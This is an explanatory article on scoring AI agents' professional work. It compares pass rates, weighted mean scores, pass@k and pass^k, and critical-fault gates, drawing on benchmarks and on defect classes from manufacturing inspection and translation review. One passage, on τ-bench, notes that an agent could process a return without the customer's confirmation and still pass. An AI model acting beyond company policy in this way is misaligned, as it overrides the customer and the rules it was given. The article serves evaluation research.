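# Pass rate and mean score in agent evaluation: why passing every critical criterion does not make an output fit for use

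## How is an AI agent's work turned into a number?

Pass rate and mean score are two ways of summarising how well an artificial intelligence (AI) agent does professional work. Evaluators calculate both from the same checklist marks, but the two can give very different impressions of the same piece of work. Neither is enough to determine whether the work is fit for use, because a financial model can pass every check that experts call critical and still be something no banker would send to a client.

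### From a request to a list of verdicts

An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system, a code interpreter or a database. Ordinary software called the harness gives the model the request, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. Test results measure the model and the harness together, as Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

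The deliverable is the finished work that the agent hands over, such as a workbook, slide deck, memo or code change. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) of 200 jobs from 83 occupations, 176 of which call for a standalone file. In one published example, the agent receives nine files of maps, elevation data, council records and screening rules. It has to work out which city an unlabelled map shows, then write an illustrated report ranking the five best council buildings for rooftop solar panels. Such a report has no answer key, because two competent analysts would write it differently.

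A program can grade a task that has exactly one correct outcome. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built customer-service tasks in which an agent changes orders or flight bookings in a database. Their program compares the final database with the only correct one and checks the agent's replies for required facts. They conceded that passing this test might be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent could violate company policy by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still leave the database correct.

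For open-ended work, evaluators use a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one task's output. Each criterion is a single statement that a grader marks as met or not met. Professionals in the field usually write the rubric. Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) published one in *GDP.xlsx* for a question about a medical data dictionary, a file that lists the fields on patient forms. The person asking wants the codes that identify patients who are housebound or have arthritis. The seven criteria include giving all eight housebound codes, giving no housebound code that does not belong, and stating that the baseline form has no arthritis field. The request does not mention this missing field, but a colleague would want to know about it.

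Rubrics vary greatly in length. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks, averages about four criteria per task and includes only must-haves. Singh and colleagues' rubrics average 71 criteria, which range from essential to marginal.

When criteria differ in importance, experts give each one a weight, the number of points it contributes to the score. Singh and colleagues use whole numbers from 1 to 5. Other evaluators use labels, as Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues (2026) do in *sudo L7*, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks. Missing a "critical" criterion makes the work fail, missing a "major" one may make it fail, and missing a "minor" one is rarely decisive. They rank the "crux", the point of the task, above all three. In general, a criterion is critical if experts judge that failing it makes the whole output unacceptable.

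The grader decides whether the output meets each criterion. Anthropic distinguishes between code, model and human graders. Code is fast and repeatable but tends to reject valid answers that do not match the expected pattern. Human experts set the standard for quality but are slow and expensive. Models can grade open-ended work, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need to be calibrated against human verdicts.

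Extracting the text from a workbook or slide deck loses the charts, and an image of the page hides the formulas, so the grader in Singh and colleagues' benchmark is itself an agent. It opens the files in an isolated container, renders pages as images, runs code to inspect the formulas, and returns a pass or fail on each criterion with a justification. It is not given the files that the agent being graded worked from, because each criterion already states the expected value or property.

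Heiner and colleagues use a grader that returns "pass", "partial" or "fail" on each criterion without information about how severe a failure would be, and they apply the severities afterwards. They can therefore calculate a score, a pass rate or the result of any other scoring rule from the same stored verdicts, without grading again.

### The mean score

For a single task, the weighted score is the share of available points that the output earns:

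Score = 100 × (sum of weights of criteria met) / (sum of all weights)

Suppose a rubric has three criteria, worth 10, 5 and 1 points, and a memo meets the ones worth 10 and 1. The memo earns 11 of 16 points, for a score of about 69%. The mean score is the average of these percentages over all tasks in the benchmark. Each task counts equally, whether its rubric has 20 criteria or 150.

If every criterion has the same weight, the score is the percentage of criteria met. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores freelance jobs from the online marketplace Upwork this way. *DeliverBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage professional projects, extends the formula by including some criteria that describe faults and giving them negative weights, so an output loses points for the faults it contains. The final score is limited to between 0 and 100.

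A percentage score gives partial credit, so it can distinguish between two outputs that both fail as finished work but complete different amounts of the job. Vidgen and colleagues point out that this makes the score more informative than a pass or fail for training a model, because the model gets a signal for partial progress. But the score does not show which criteria failed.

### Three rules that all go by the name "pass rate"

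A pass rate is the share of outputs that count as acceptable under a given rule. Evaluators use at least three different rules, so anyone reporting a pass rate needs to state which one they used.

Under the all-criteria rule, an output passes only if it meets every criterion in the rubric. Garre and colleagues use this rule to rank models. Vidgen and colleagues also apply it, explaining that none of their criteria are optional. The rule is harder to justify for a rubric that also covers matters of taste.

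Under the more selective critical-criteria rule, an output passes if it meets every critical criterion, whatever happens to the rest. This kind of rule is a gate, meaning that the whole output fails if any criterion in a named set fails. In sudo L7, the gate consists of the crux and critical criteria, 374 out of 1,287, and a "partial" on any of them counts as a miss. Major and minor failures never block a pass, even when a criterion's label means that missing it may ruin the work.

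Evaluators choose which criteria an output must pass. Yi and colleagues sort criteria into critical, important, optional and "pitfall" (something to avoid), and count a job as complete only if it passes every critical and important criterion. They call the resulting measure a completion rate. They caution that their rubrics favour objective, quickly checked points and do not fully capture what a client responds to, such as polish and communication.

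Under the score-threshold rule, an output passes if its score reaches a fixed minimum. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday jobs such as planning a trip or comparing products, requires at least 85%. Its graders rate each component from 1 to 5, and an output also fails if any component is rated below 3. The researchers decided against failing an output for missing a single check, because a problem such as a cited web page that fails to load may matter little to the work as a whole.

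An output that meets every criterion passes under all three rules, but the rules can give different results for other outputs. One output may reach the score threshold while failing a critical criterion, and another may meet every critical criterion but lose so many points on lesser ones that it misses the threshold. A 40% pass rate on one benchmark may therefore represent quite different performance from a 40% pass rate on another.

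Some evaluators combine a gate with a score. In *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge work, failing any mandatory criterion reduces the task's score to zero. An output that meets them all receives

0.40 + 0.35 × (share of "good-to-have" criteria met) + 0.25 × (share of "ideal" criteria met)

so its score lies between 0.40 and 1. The argument for the zero is that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well it reads, and partial credit would reward fluency. *DeliverBench* keeps the two apart: its "fatal-gate" criteria have a weight of zero, and graders check them separately from the score.

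### More than one attempt

An agent given the same request twice usually produces two different deliverables, and one may pass while the other fails, so evaluators often run each task several times. The simplest summary is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt passes, averaged over tasks. Two other measures summarize results over k attempts.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If an agent passes a task 75% of the time, the chance that three attempts all fail is 0.25³, or about 1.6%, so pass@3 is about 98%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces the measure to the paper in which Chen and colleagues presented Codex, a model that writes computer code.

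The measure pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts pass. For the same agent, pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. Yao and colleagues introduced it for work such as customer service, where a company needs the agent to get the same request right every time.

In practice nobody knows the true 75%. Evaluators run n attempts, count the c that pass, and consider every possible group of k attempts out of the n. The share of groups that contain at least one pass estimates pass@k, and the share that contain nothing but passes estimates pass^k:

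pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Evaluators compute these values for each task, then average them over all tasks. When k = 1, both formulas give c/n, the ordinary pass rate.

Because pass^3 is calculated for each task and then averaged, raising a benchmark's overall pass rate to the third power can give the wrong answer. If one agent always passes half of its tasks and always fails the rest, and another has an even chance of passing each task, both have a pass@1 of 50%. But pass^3 is 50% for the first agent and 12.5% for the second. Cubing the overall pass rate would give 12.5% for both, which is wrong for the first agent.

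Both estimates assume that the attempts are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* warns against a related confusion, in which evaluators enter the number of test cases for a single submission instead of the number of attempts. Similarly, 150 rubric criteria applied to one workbook are 150 checks on one attempt. Small samples can also mislead, because an agent that fails every observed attempt at a task might still be able to pass it, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes explicit.

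The relevant measure depends on who has to find the good attempt. With computer code, a set of tests can often pick out the working version from ten candidates with little effort, so pass@10 describes a result the user can obtain. With a long financial model, somebody has to check each candidate by hand, so a high pass@k is much less useful. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) suggests that a wide gap between pass@k and pass^k means success depends heavily on chance, and it criticizes many papers for reporting only pass@1, too often from a single run.

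Both measures also depend on the pass rule the evaluators chose, so a figure such as "pass^3" is incomplete without it. Vidgen and colleagues, who use the all-criteria rule, ran each task eight times and summarized the same attempts in several ways. Gemini 3 Flash, the leading model in their January 2026 results, had a pass@1 of 24.0%, a pass@8 of 36.7%, a pass^8 of 13.4% and a mean score of 39.5%.

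### An invented rubric for a merger model

In a made-up example, a banker asks an agent for a merger model, a spreadsheet that combines two companies' accounts to estimate whether a takeover would raise or lower the buyer's earnings per share. The rubric has 150 criteria at four weight levels. The weight levels come from *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of investment banking work, but the counts and criteria below are invented.

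| Kind of criterion | Number | Points each | Points in all | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 10 | 10 | 100 | On the combined balance sheet, total assets equal total liabilities plus equity. |
| Major | 40 | 5 | 200 | Cost savings from the merger equal 10% of the two companies' combined overheads, as the banker specified. |
| Minor | 60 | 3 | 180 | Share prices appear with a dollar sign and two decimal places. |
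| Nice to have | 40 | 1 | 40 | One blank row separates each section from the next. |
| Total | 150 | | 520 | |

Under the critical-criteria rule, only the ten criteria in the top row can fail the workbook. The other 140 affect its score alone.

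## How can the same work earn a high mean score and a low pass rate?

Suppose two agents each return a workbook for the merger-model request. Workbook A meets 149 of the 150 criteria, but its combined balance sheet does not balance. It earns 510 of the 520 points (98%) but fails the critical-criteria rule. Workbook B meets the ten critical criteria and none of the other 140. It earns 100 of the 520 points (19%) but passes.

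A weighted average lets strengths offset faults in proportion to their weights. Under this rubric, failing a critical criterion loses 10 points, as many as failing two major criteria or ten nice-to-have ones. An agent that gets the balance sheet wrong can therefore make up the lost points by tidying the layout. A gate doesn't allow this, so a workbook whose balance sheet does not balance fails however good the rest of it is.

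Evaluators could make an average work like a gate by choosing extreme weights. The 140 lesser criteria are worth 420 points in total, so each critical criterion would have to be worth at least 421. Out of 4,630 points, Workbook B would then score 4,210 and Workbook A 4,209, and a pass mark of 4,210 would separate them exactly as the gate does. But the 140 lesser criteria would together account for only about nine percentage points of the score. With weights such as 10, 5, 3 and 1, failing a critical criterion only loses somewhat more points than failing a lesser one.

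The pass rate can also be higher than the mean score. If an agent produced only copies of Workbook B, its mean score would be 19% and its critical-criteria pass rate would be 100%. Under the all-criteria rule, however, the mean score is always at least as high as the pass rate, because every passing output scores 100%.

### How small failure rates compound

When an output must meet ten critical criteria to pass, passing is much harder than meeting any one of them. Suppose an agent meets each criterion 95% of the time, and failing one doesn't change its chance of failing another. It will then meet all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If it meets each criterion 80% of the time, it will meet all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

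| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all 10 | All 20 | All 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 1% | practically 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.05% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 22% |

The last column applies the all-criteria rule to the whole merger-model rubric. An agent that met each criterion 99% of the time would have a mean score of 99%, yet nearly four in five of its workbooks would fail. The column for ten criteria shows that an agent needs to be about 99% reliable on each one to meet them all 90% of the time.

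The assumption that criteria fail independently is convenient but often poor, and it affects the pass rate. Suppose each of the ten critical criteria fails in exactly five of 100 workbooks, for a total of 50 failures. If every failure is in a different workbook, 50 workbooks fail and the pass rate is 50%. If all the failures are in the same five workbooks, the pass rate is 95%. If the failures are independent, it is about 60%. The agent meets 95% of the critical criteria in all three cases, so that average alone is not enough to work out the pass rate.

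The pass rate, meaning the share of outputs that meet every criterion, cannot exceed the share that meet the most frequently failed criterion. It also cannot fall below 100% minus the sum of the separate failure rates, or below zero if that sum is more than 100%. If 80% of outputs meet each of ten criteria, the failure rates add up to 200%, so the pass rate could be anything from 0% to 80%.

Failures in a financial model are likely to cluster because one error can cause several in the same workbook. A wrong share count, for example, changes the purchase price, the number of new shares and the combined earnings per share, each of which may have its own criterion. For a given mean score, clustering raises the pass rate because the failures fall in fewer outputs.

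### The gap in published results

Three benchmarks from 2026 report an average and a pass rate for the same models, though each defines them in its own way.

Vidgen and colleagues, who use the all-criteria rule, collected eight attempts from each agent on each of 480 tasks, or 3,840 per agent. Most of the tasks ask for a short message rather than a file. On the 92 tasks with only one criterion, an output can score only 0% or 100%.

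*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated iPhone whose 26 apps hold the messages, bank records and travel plans of one fictional person. A typical task is to find a food order, match it with the bank charge and the emailed receipt, and write down any difference in price. Each of the 133 tasks has between 4 and 13 criteria, with an average of 8.4. An AI grader judged from the whole run whether the agent had done the job, and also marked each criterion separately. Passing an agent only on the tasks where it met every criterion would have changed its pass rate by at most about 2.3 percentage points.

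Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) asks the kind of question that a junior analyst answers from company filings. Its main measure, "partial credit", is a weighted average, but an answer scores zero if it fails any "dealbreaker", a check for a fact or number without which the answer is unsatisfactory. Its stricter measure, "all-pass", requires an answer to pass every check. Vals AI ran each model three times and used a panel of three AI graders.

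| Benchmark and date | Model | Average | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and colleagues, January 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 39.5% | 24.0% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 38.7% | 23.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8% | 18.4% |
| | Kimi K2 Thinking | 11.5% | 4.0% |
| Jang and colleagues, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 52% |
| | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 29% | 11% |
| Vals AI, October 2026 | Best result on each measure | 65.4% | 50.9% or 55.8% |

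The last row has two pass rates because Vals AI gives the best all-pass result as 50.88% in its discussion of results and 55.79% in its description of the test. All of these figures include grading mistakes, which can distort a pass rate more than a mean score.

The table does not show what the individual attempts looked like. A mean score of 39.5% suggests work that is about two-fifths complete, but few of Gemini 3 Flash's attempts fit that description. It met every criterion in 24.0% of attempts and none in 40.3%. Another 3.2% ran past the limit of 250 steps. Only the remaining 32.6% earned partial credit. Under the all-criteria rule, the mean score is the pass rate plus whatever the partial successes contribute:

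Mean score = pass rate + (share of attempts with partial credit × their average score)

If the attempts that ran out of steps scored zero, the partial successes must have averaged about 48%, because they made up 32.6% of attempts and added 15.5 points to the mean score. The same calculation gives about 47% for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For all three models, then, the gap between mean score and pass rate comes from about a third of the attempts, which met around half of their criteria on average.

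In the phone results, failures tended to cluster in the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 met 81% of criteria on average. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed a task with eight criteria about 19% of the time (0.81⁸), but it passed 52% of the tasks. This is partly because some tasks were easy for it and others were nearly impossible. It passed 82% of the single-app tasks and 37% of those that required several apps. Failures also cluster within a run because an agent that gets stuck at the checkout screen never reaches the later steps, so it fails all the criteria that depend on them. In one run that used only screenshots, the same model found the restaurant and filled the basket, but it spent its remaining steps on a payment control, never opened the messaging app, and met 20% of the criteria.

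Jang and colleagues conclude that binary pass rates understate what agents can do. The 81% supports a weaker version of this claim, since the model must have met around 60% of the criteria on the tasks it failed. But a user who asked for a reorder and a message to a colleague, and got neither, may not care how many screens the agent navigated correctly.

The remaining gap of 10 to 15 points in the Vals AI results has a different source. A failed dealbreaker already lowers the average, so the gap comes mostly from answers that got the essential facts right but missed something less important. Anyone who reads "partial credit" as an ordinary mean score would therefore underestimate the models' plain average and miss how many answers scored zero. The averages also vary widely by type of question, with the best model reaching 84.8% for earnings analysis and the best for financial modelling reaching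 34.5%. A financial model links many inputs and calculations, so there are more chances for a single error to spoil the figures that follow.

Software benchmarks can also average over tests rather than tasks. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026) has 50 programming tasks with a total of 449 automated tests. Its "task success rate" is the share of tasks on which every test passes, and its "test pass rate" is the share of the 449 tests that pass. Tasks with more tests therefore have more influence on the test pass rate than they would on a mean score that counts each task equally.

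Some tests may also pass before the agent has done anything. Regression tests check that a change has not broken what already worked, so they normally pass on the original code. *SWE-Residual* (2026), which hands one agent's unfinished code to another agent to complete, warns that the share of tests passed describes the code's current state, not how much of the job the first agent completed. An agent that changed nothing could earn a respectable mean score and still fail every task, because the tests for the requested feature would not pass.

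### Scores with a gate inside them

The hybrid rule in *KWBench* gives an output zero if it fails any mandatory criterion and at least 40% otherwise. This rule would reverse the ranking of the two workbooks, because Workbook A would score 0% and Workbook B would score 40%.

One task in Ankit Maloo's benchmark shows why he thinks some faults should not be averaged away. A manager asks for a performance improvement plan, the formal document that tells an employee what to change to keep the job. The employee is a senior engineer who once sued a former employer for wrongful termination and is the only person who understands three critical systems. If the plan sets a goal such as taking part in code reviews, he can argue that his colleagues refused to cooperate. If it relies on peer feedback, he can argue that his peers conspired against him. One weak goal gives his lawyer an argument, even if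 four others are sound. The mandatory criteria cover these mistakes. Every leading model Maloo tested wrote a conventional plan and scored zero.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result in April 2026, clearing the gate on 27.9% of 223 tasks of this kind. Its mean score was 22.6%. Because failed outputs score zero, the mean score equals the pass rate multiplied by the average score of the outputs that passed. GPT-5.4, for example, passed 21.1% of its tasks and averaged 84.1% on those, which gives 17.7% overall. The averages for passing outputs are similar across models, from 71.7% to 84.1% among the top 12, so most of the variation in the mean score comes from the pass rate, and the hybrid score ranks models in much the same order as the gate alone would.

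Maloo takes this similarity as evidence that models differ in recognising the real problem but hardly at all in how well they then carry out the work. But the formula exaggerates the similarity. Every passing output gets 40 points for passing, so differences on the remaining criteria can move its score by only 60 points. If we subtract the 40 points and rescale the rest, a score of 71.7% corresponds to meeting about 53% of the non-mandatory criteria by weight, and 84.1% corresponds to about 74%, so the spread is 21 points rather than 12. The better evidence for Maloo's reading comes from the 26 tasks that both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 passed, on which they averaged 81.6% and 81.9%.

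Outputs that scored zero still met roughly half of the non-mandatory ("good-to-have") criteria across models. Claude Opus 4.6 met about 60% of them on the 158 tasks where it failed the gate, and GPT-5.4 met about 55% on the tasks it failed. The failing outputs extracted the right data and set it out in a professional format, but they answered the wrong question. A plain average would have rewarded this work with a middling score. The zero is harsh, though, because it gives a well-researched report with one bad recommendation the same score as a blank page.

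These results somewhat favour the models because each figure comes from the best of three complete runs, although the runs usually differed by only one to three points. No human professionals attempted the tasks, so it is unclear how many would have met the same standard for passing. A single AI model graded all the outputs.

*DeliverBench* applies its gate to whole projects. Each of its 11 projects ends with a package of files, and any "fatal" fault in the package reduces the project's final score to zero. This happened in two of the 77 results from seven agents, to Kimi K3 on a company refinancing and to GLM 5.2 on a drug safety report. Kimi K3 still averaged 59.4 over all 11 projects, just behind Qwen 3.8 Max on 60.4. If it had scored 28.4 on the refinancing, as the weakest of the other six agents did, its average would have been about 62, ahead of Qwen 3.8 Max. The zero lowered Kimi K3's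 rank, but it is hard to see in the average. The gate stops an agent from making up for a fatal fault within a project, but averaging lets good work on the other ten projects make up for it.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FinProBench*, chose a penalty instead of a gate. Their rubrics for financial work give desirable properties 1, 2, 3 or 5 points and take points away for what they call catastrophic failures:

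Score = (points for properties present − points for catastrophic failures) / (all positive points available)

A typical rubric has 43 criteria, and the researchers aim for about half of the positive ones to be worth 1 point, 30% to be worth 2 and the rest to be worth 3 or more. That implies roughly 75 to 90 points in total. The largest penalty, 5 points for a catastrophic failure, would then lower an output's score by only 5 to 7 percentage points, so a report with no other faults would still score about 94%. Because other strengths can offset a catastrophic failure, readers need a separate count to know how many outputs contained one.

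### Near misses and models that all score zero

One objection to pass rates is that they treat an output with one small fault the same as an output with nothing right. Near misses are common. In *SWE-Residual*, 88 of the 165 unfinished pieces of code from one benchmark (53.3%) still failed only one to three tests, and 147 of the 165 had broken none of the tests that originally passed. Jang and colleagues examined 422 failed runs by five leading models and found that in 23% of them the agent had met at least two-thirds of the criteria and then stopped too early.

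Mean scores also lose near misses within individual criteria, because each criterion is usually marked pass or fail. Vals AI describes a small model, GPT 5.4 Nano, that built a valuation from forecast cash flows. Its numbers were close to the expected ones but outside the permitted margin, so it got no credit on most of the checks. When evaluators write a criterion, they decide whether a nearly correct figure earns any credit, and averaging the results afterwards cannot change that decision.

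Another objection is that pass rates stop distinguishing between models when the models fail nearly every task. The best of the 22 combinations of agent and model in *SWE-Bench Mobile* completed 6 of the 50 tasks (12%). That leaves only seven possible results, from zero to six tasks, so many of the combinations must be tied. Similarly, in *DeliverBench*, none of the final packages from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash for the 11 projects reached the threshold score of 75, although the agents' mean scores were 58.2, 44.5 and 40.4. A manager choosing between the three would want to know about the 18-point difference between the highest and lowest means.

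Thresholds can also exaggerate differences between agents. On the 150 smaller tasks that make up the same projects, Claude Opus 5 averaged 79.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 76.7, but Claude scored at least 90 on half of the tasks and GPT did so on 36%. A small difference in score can decide whether a project passes. On one project, Qwen 3.8 Max's final package earned 74.86 and failed, while GPT-5.6 Sol's earned 76.27 and passed. With only 11 projects, changing one verdict moves an agent's pass rate by nine percentage points.

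Small differences between pass rates deserve caution even in a large test. Vidgen and colleagues collected 3,840 attempts from each model, but that was not enough to distinguish Gemini 3 Flash, with a pass rate of 24.0%, from GPT-5.2, with 23.0%. On that benchmark, using mean scores instead of pass rates greatly changed how capable the eight agents looked, but it kept them in the same order, except that it separated two that were tied.

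Defenders of pass rates can accept all of this and reply that ranking models is different from deciding whether to use one. If every agent fails nearly every task, the buyer learns from the low pass rate that none of them is dependable, and a finer ranking does not change that. Partial credit may also reward the wrong things. The zero-scoring outputs in *KWBench* earned it for competent work on a misunderstood problem, and a program the agent never changed earns it for tests that already passed, but neither output gives the client half of what they need.

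The value of a near miss depends largely on what it takes to finish it. Yi and colleagues collected some evidence on this in November 2025 by testing three agents on 322 small freelance jobs with clear requirements. Experts graded the work under the benchmark's strict completion rule. On the first attempt, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of the jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.9% and GPT-5 19.6%. The experts then explained what was wrong with many of the failed jobs, and the agents tried again.

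On these retried jobs, the average share of criteria met rose by roughly 40 to 70% relative to its earlier level, yet only 18 to 23% of the jobs were completed. Over all 322 jobs, however, completion rates rose by 11 to 14 percentage points and average scores by only 6 to 9. The pass rate can therefore rise more than the average score when the agent fixes the last criteria that a job was failing. The study did not test a second attempt without feedback, so some of the gain may have come simply from trying again.

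Yi and colleagues also set out what a buyer would do with such figures. If a method succeeds with probability *s*, a successful job is worth *V*, and the method costs *c*, its expected value is

Expected value = *s* × *V* − *c*

An extra round of expert feedback raised Claude Sonnet 4's success rate from 39.8% to 51.2%, a gain of 11.4 percentage points. If the feedback cost $10, it would pay for itself only on jobs worth more than about $88 ($10 divided by 0.114). This calculation depends on the probability that a job is acceptable, which can't be worked out from a mean score. An average of 70% could mean that seven jobs in ten were finished or that none were.

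The formula also assumes that a failed job is worth nothing, which is the main point of disagreement between the two sides. The assumption is reasonable for someone who will act on the work without checking it, such as a manager who hands an employee a defective improvement plan. It is too severe for a programmer who can see from the test results that only one function still fails, and who may be able to fix it in minutes. Workbook A could fit either case. If its balance sheet is out of balance because one cell has the wrong sign, an analyst can correct it quickly and keep work that earned 98%. If the imbalance comes from an error in how the agent combined the two companies' accounts, the analyst may have to rebuild the calculations that had passed most of the other 149 criteria.

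## How do experts decide which faults are critical?

Workbook A fails because someone labelled the balance-sheet criterion critical. Factory inspectors and translation reviewers sorted faults by seriousness long before anyone tested AI agents. Both groups base the label on how a fault affects people who rely on the work, not on the size of the mistake.

### Defective goods and faulty translations

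The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) sets out how to judge a batch of goods from a sample. It defines three classes of defect:

- A critical defect is one that "judgement and experience indicate" would endanger people who use, maintain or depend on the product, or would probably stop a major item such as a ship or aircraft from doing its job.
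- A major defect is likely to cause a failure or to make the product materially less usable.
- A minor defect has little bearing on use.

Inspectors class each article by its worst defect, so one critical defect makes it a "critical defective" even if the rest of it is sound. They allow batches more leeway by choosing an acceptable quality level, the highest average percentage of defective articles that still counts as satisfactory, and they can choose a different level for each class of defect. The department cancelled the standard in 1995 and pointed buyers to a civilian one, according to EverySpec's *MIL-STD-105E (Notice 1), Military Standard* (1995), but the military specification *MIL-DTL-51400A(EA)* defines critical and major characteristics in nearly the same words.

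Translation reviewers use a similar scale in Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that dates from 2014 and covers both human and machine translation. A reviewer marks each error in a text and gives it a type and a severity. W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines severity by the error's effect on the usability of the text, from neutral to critical. *Preliminary Stage*, a description of the scoring method, calls the top level "severe" and gives the four levels default penalties of 0, 1, 5 and 25 points. If the reviewer divides the penalties by the length of the text, the score is

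Score = 100 × (1 − penalty points / number of words)

A 1,000-word translation with one critical error and no others then scores 97.5. If that error is a wrong drug dose, the score is badly misleading. A weighted average has the same problem with Workbook A. *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, by the translation-software company Localazy, gives the penalty for a critical error as 25 points "or automatic fail", so reviewers can fail the translation outright instead of deducting points.

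### How bankers built the BankerToolBench rubrics

Lau and colleagues cite work on MQM as one precedent for their four weights. Of the 502 investment bankers they consulted, 330 only answered surveys or gave interviews about the job. The other 172 wrote the tasks, did them, reviewed them and graded the results, which took more than 5,700 hours in total.

All 172 contributors had at least two years' experience in investment banking, with an average of 3.4. Analysts and associates, the two junior ranks, made up 85% of the group, and vice presidents, directors and managing directors made up 13%. Each passed a test of banking knowledge and accuracy and spent a day learning to write rubrics. The mix of ranks suits a benchmark of junior bankers' work, but it means that most of the people deciding what is unacceptable came from the ranks that prepare such work rather than the ranks that approve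 it.

Each task went through the same steps:

1. The author chose a job they had done at their bank and wrote a request much like the one they had received from a senior colleague.
2. The author did the job with the files and tools that the agent would have, adding any files that turned out to be missing. This took five hours on average and up to 21.
3. The researchers ran an AI agent on the same request.
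4. The author compared the agent's files with their own and wrote the rubric.
5. A second banker with experience of writing rubrics commented on the task or edited it, and the two passed it back and forth until both were satisfied.
6. Two further bankers each accepted or rejected the whole task. If either rejected it, it went back to step 5.

The order of the first four steps matters because an author who has just built the model knows which figures the others depend on. When the author then sees the agent's version, they notice faults that a banker might not think to list because a trained colleague would rarely make them, such as a spreadsheet full of typed-in numbers where there should be formulas.

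Authors put every criterion in one of six categories, which experienced bankers had agreed on:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Technical correctness | The method, the workings of the financial model and the key figures |
| Client readiness and presentation | Formatting, structure, terminology and polish |
| Instruction following | Files, assumptions and formats that the request specified |
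| Transparency and auditability | Sources, stated assumptions and the reasons for judgment calls |
| Internal consistency | Names, numbers and formulas that match across files, tabs and slides |
| Risk and compliance | Risks, caveats and legal disclaimers |

The author also gave each criterion a weight of 1, 3, 5 or 10, with 10 meaning critical. One published task asks for a merger model in which Raytheon buys General Dynamics. Its rubric has 167 criteria, and three of the critical ones require that the balance sheet balances, that the money raised equals the money spent (about $122.6 billion, within 5%), and that calculated values are live formulas. The last is critical because bankers change a model's inputs to see how the results change, and typed-in numbers do not update.

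### The check on critical criteria

A weight of 10 shows only that the rubric's author thinks that criterion matters more than lower-weighted ones, which is not enough to justify a gate. Bankers therefore reviewed every weight-10 criterion in every rubric to confirm that a deliverable that failed it would be unacceptable to send to a client.

This makes the critical label more meaningful than a large number of points. But the label applies to one fault at a time, so it doesn't rule out work like Workbook B, which has many lesser faults and no critical ones.

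Lau and colleagues tested whether the number of points affects their results. They recalculated the scores with equal weights, with weights of 1, 2, 4 and 6, and with weights of 1, 9, 25 and 100. GPT-5.4 came first every time, and no model moved by more than one place. This is reassuring for anyone who ranks models by mean score, but it reveals little about the critical-criteria pass rate, which depends on which criteria are labelled critical, not on how many points they are worth. Testing how the labels affect the pass rate would require moving criteria into and out of the critical group.

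### Where the experts disagreed

To write rubrics, Lau and colleagues first asked committees of bankers to grade one another's deliverables, and some made by AI, however they liked. Different bankers pointed out different flaws in the same files. Committees struggled to agree on criteria, and their rubrics for similar tasks differed haphazardly.

Some of this disagreement was useful. Two bankers who notice different flaws can both be right, and combining their lists gives a fuller rubric, which is partly why the rubrics grew to an average of 150 criteria. Haphazard differences between similar tasks are harder to defend, because if one author marks a criterion critical and another marks it major, an agent's pass rate depends partly on who wrote its tasks.

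The researchers responded with three aids. A language model drafted criteria for authors to adapt. The researchers also gave authors targets for the number and weight of criteria in each category, with the most weight on technical correctness, as senior bankers had advised. The third aid was a set of templates for common types of task. For example, every financial model of a leveraged buyout (buying a company mostly with borrowed money) depends on certain values, such as earnings and debt, so an author using that template only had to fill in the right figures.

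Templates make rubrics more consistent, but if the template for a leveraged buyout lacks a critical check, every rubric based on it may lack that check too. An author who starts from a machine-written draft may also spend more effort correcting its criteria than thinking of missing ones. As a safeguard, reviewers were supposed to look for missing criteria, but the later reviewers saw the same draft as the author.

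### Critical faults in software engineering

Heiner and colleagues had senior software engineers, at staff level or above, write the 60 tasks in sudo L7. Most tasks are set in private code that companies run. The requests, such as "Make this faster", are deliberately vague, like many that engineers receive at work. The engineers also wrote the rubrics for their tasks. One of the project's strongest engineers reviewed each rubric, and a more senior reviewer settled any disagreement.

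| Severity | Number of criteria | Definition | Can it fail an attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crux | 69 | The point of the task | Yes |
| Critical | 305 | Missing it sinks the work | Yes |
| Major | 632 | Missing it may sink the work | No |
| Minor | 191 | Worth getting right, rarely decisive | No |
| Extra credit | 90 | Goes beyond the request | No |

A task can have at most two crux criteria, and six of the 60 tasks have none. On average, a task has about six criteria that can cause an attempt to fail.

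Of these 374 gating criteria, 203 (54%) lack the "functional correctness" tag, which marks criteria about whether the requested code works. Most of the 203 concern how the agent checked its work, questioned the request, explained itself, reported what it had done, or dealt with setbacks. Like the mandatory criteria in *KWBench*, some test whether the agent noticed a problem the request did not mention. In one task, the user asks for a spelling correction in a configuration file for Terraform, a tool that sets up computer infrastructure. Deploying the corrected file could replace a load balancer, the component that spreads traffic across servers. The rubric requires the agent to notice this and warn the user before deployment.

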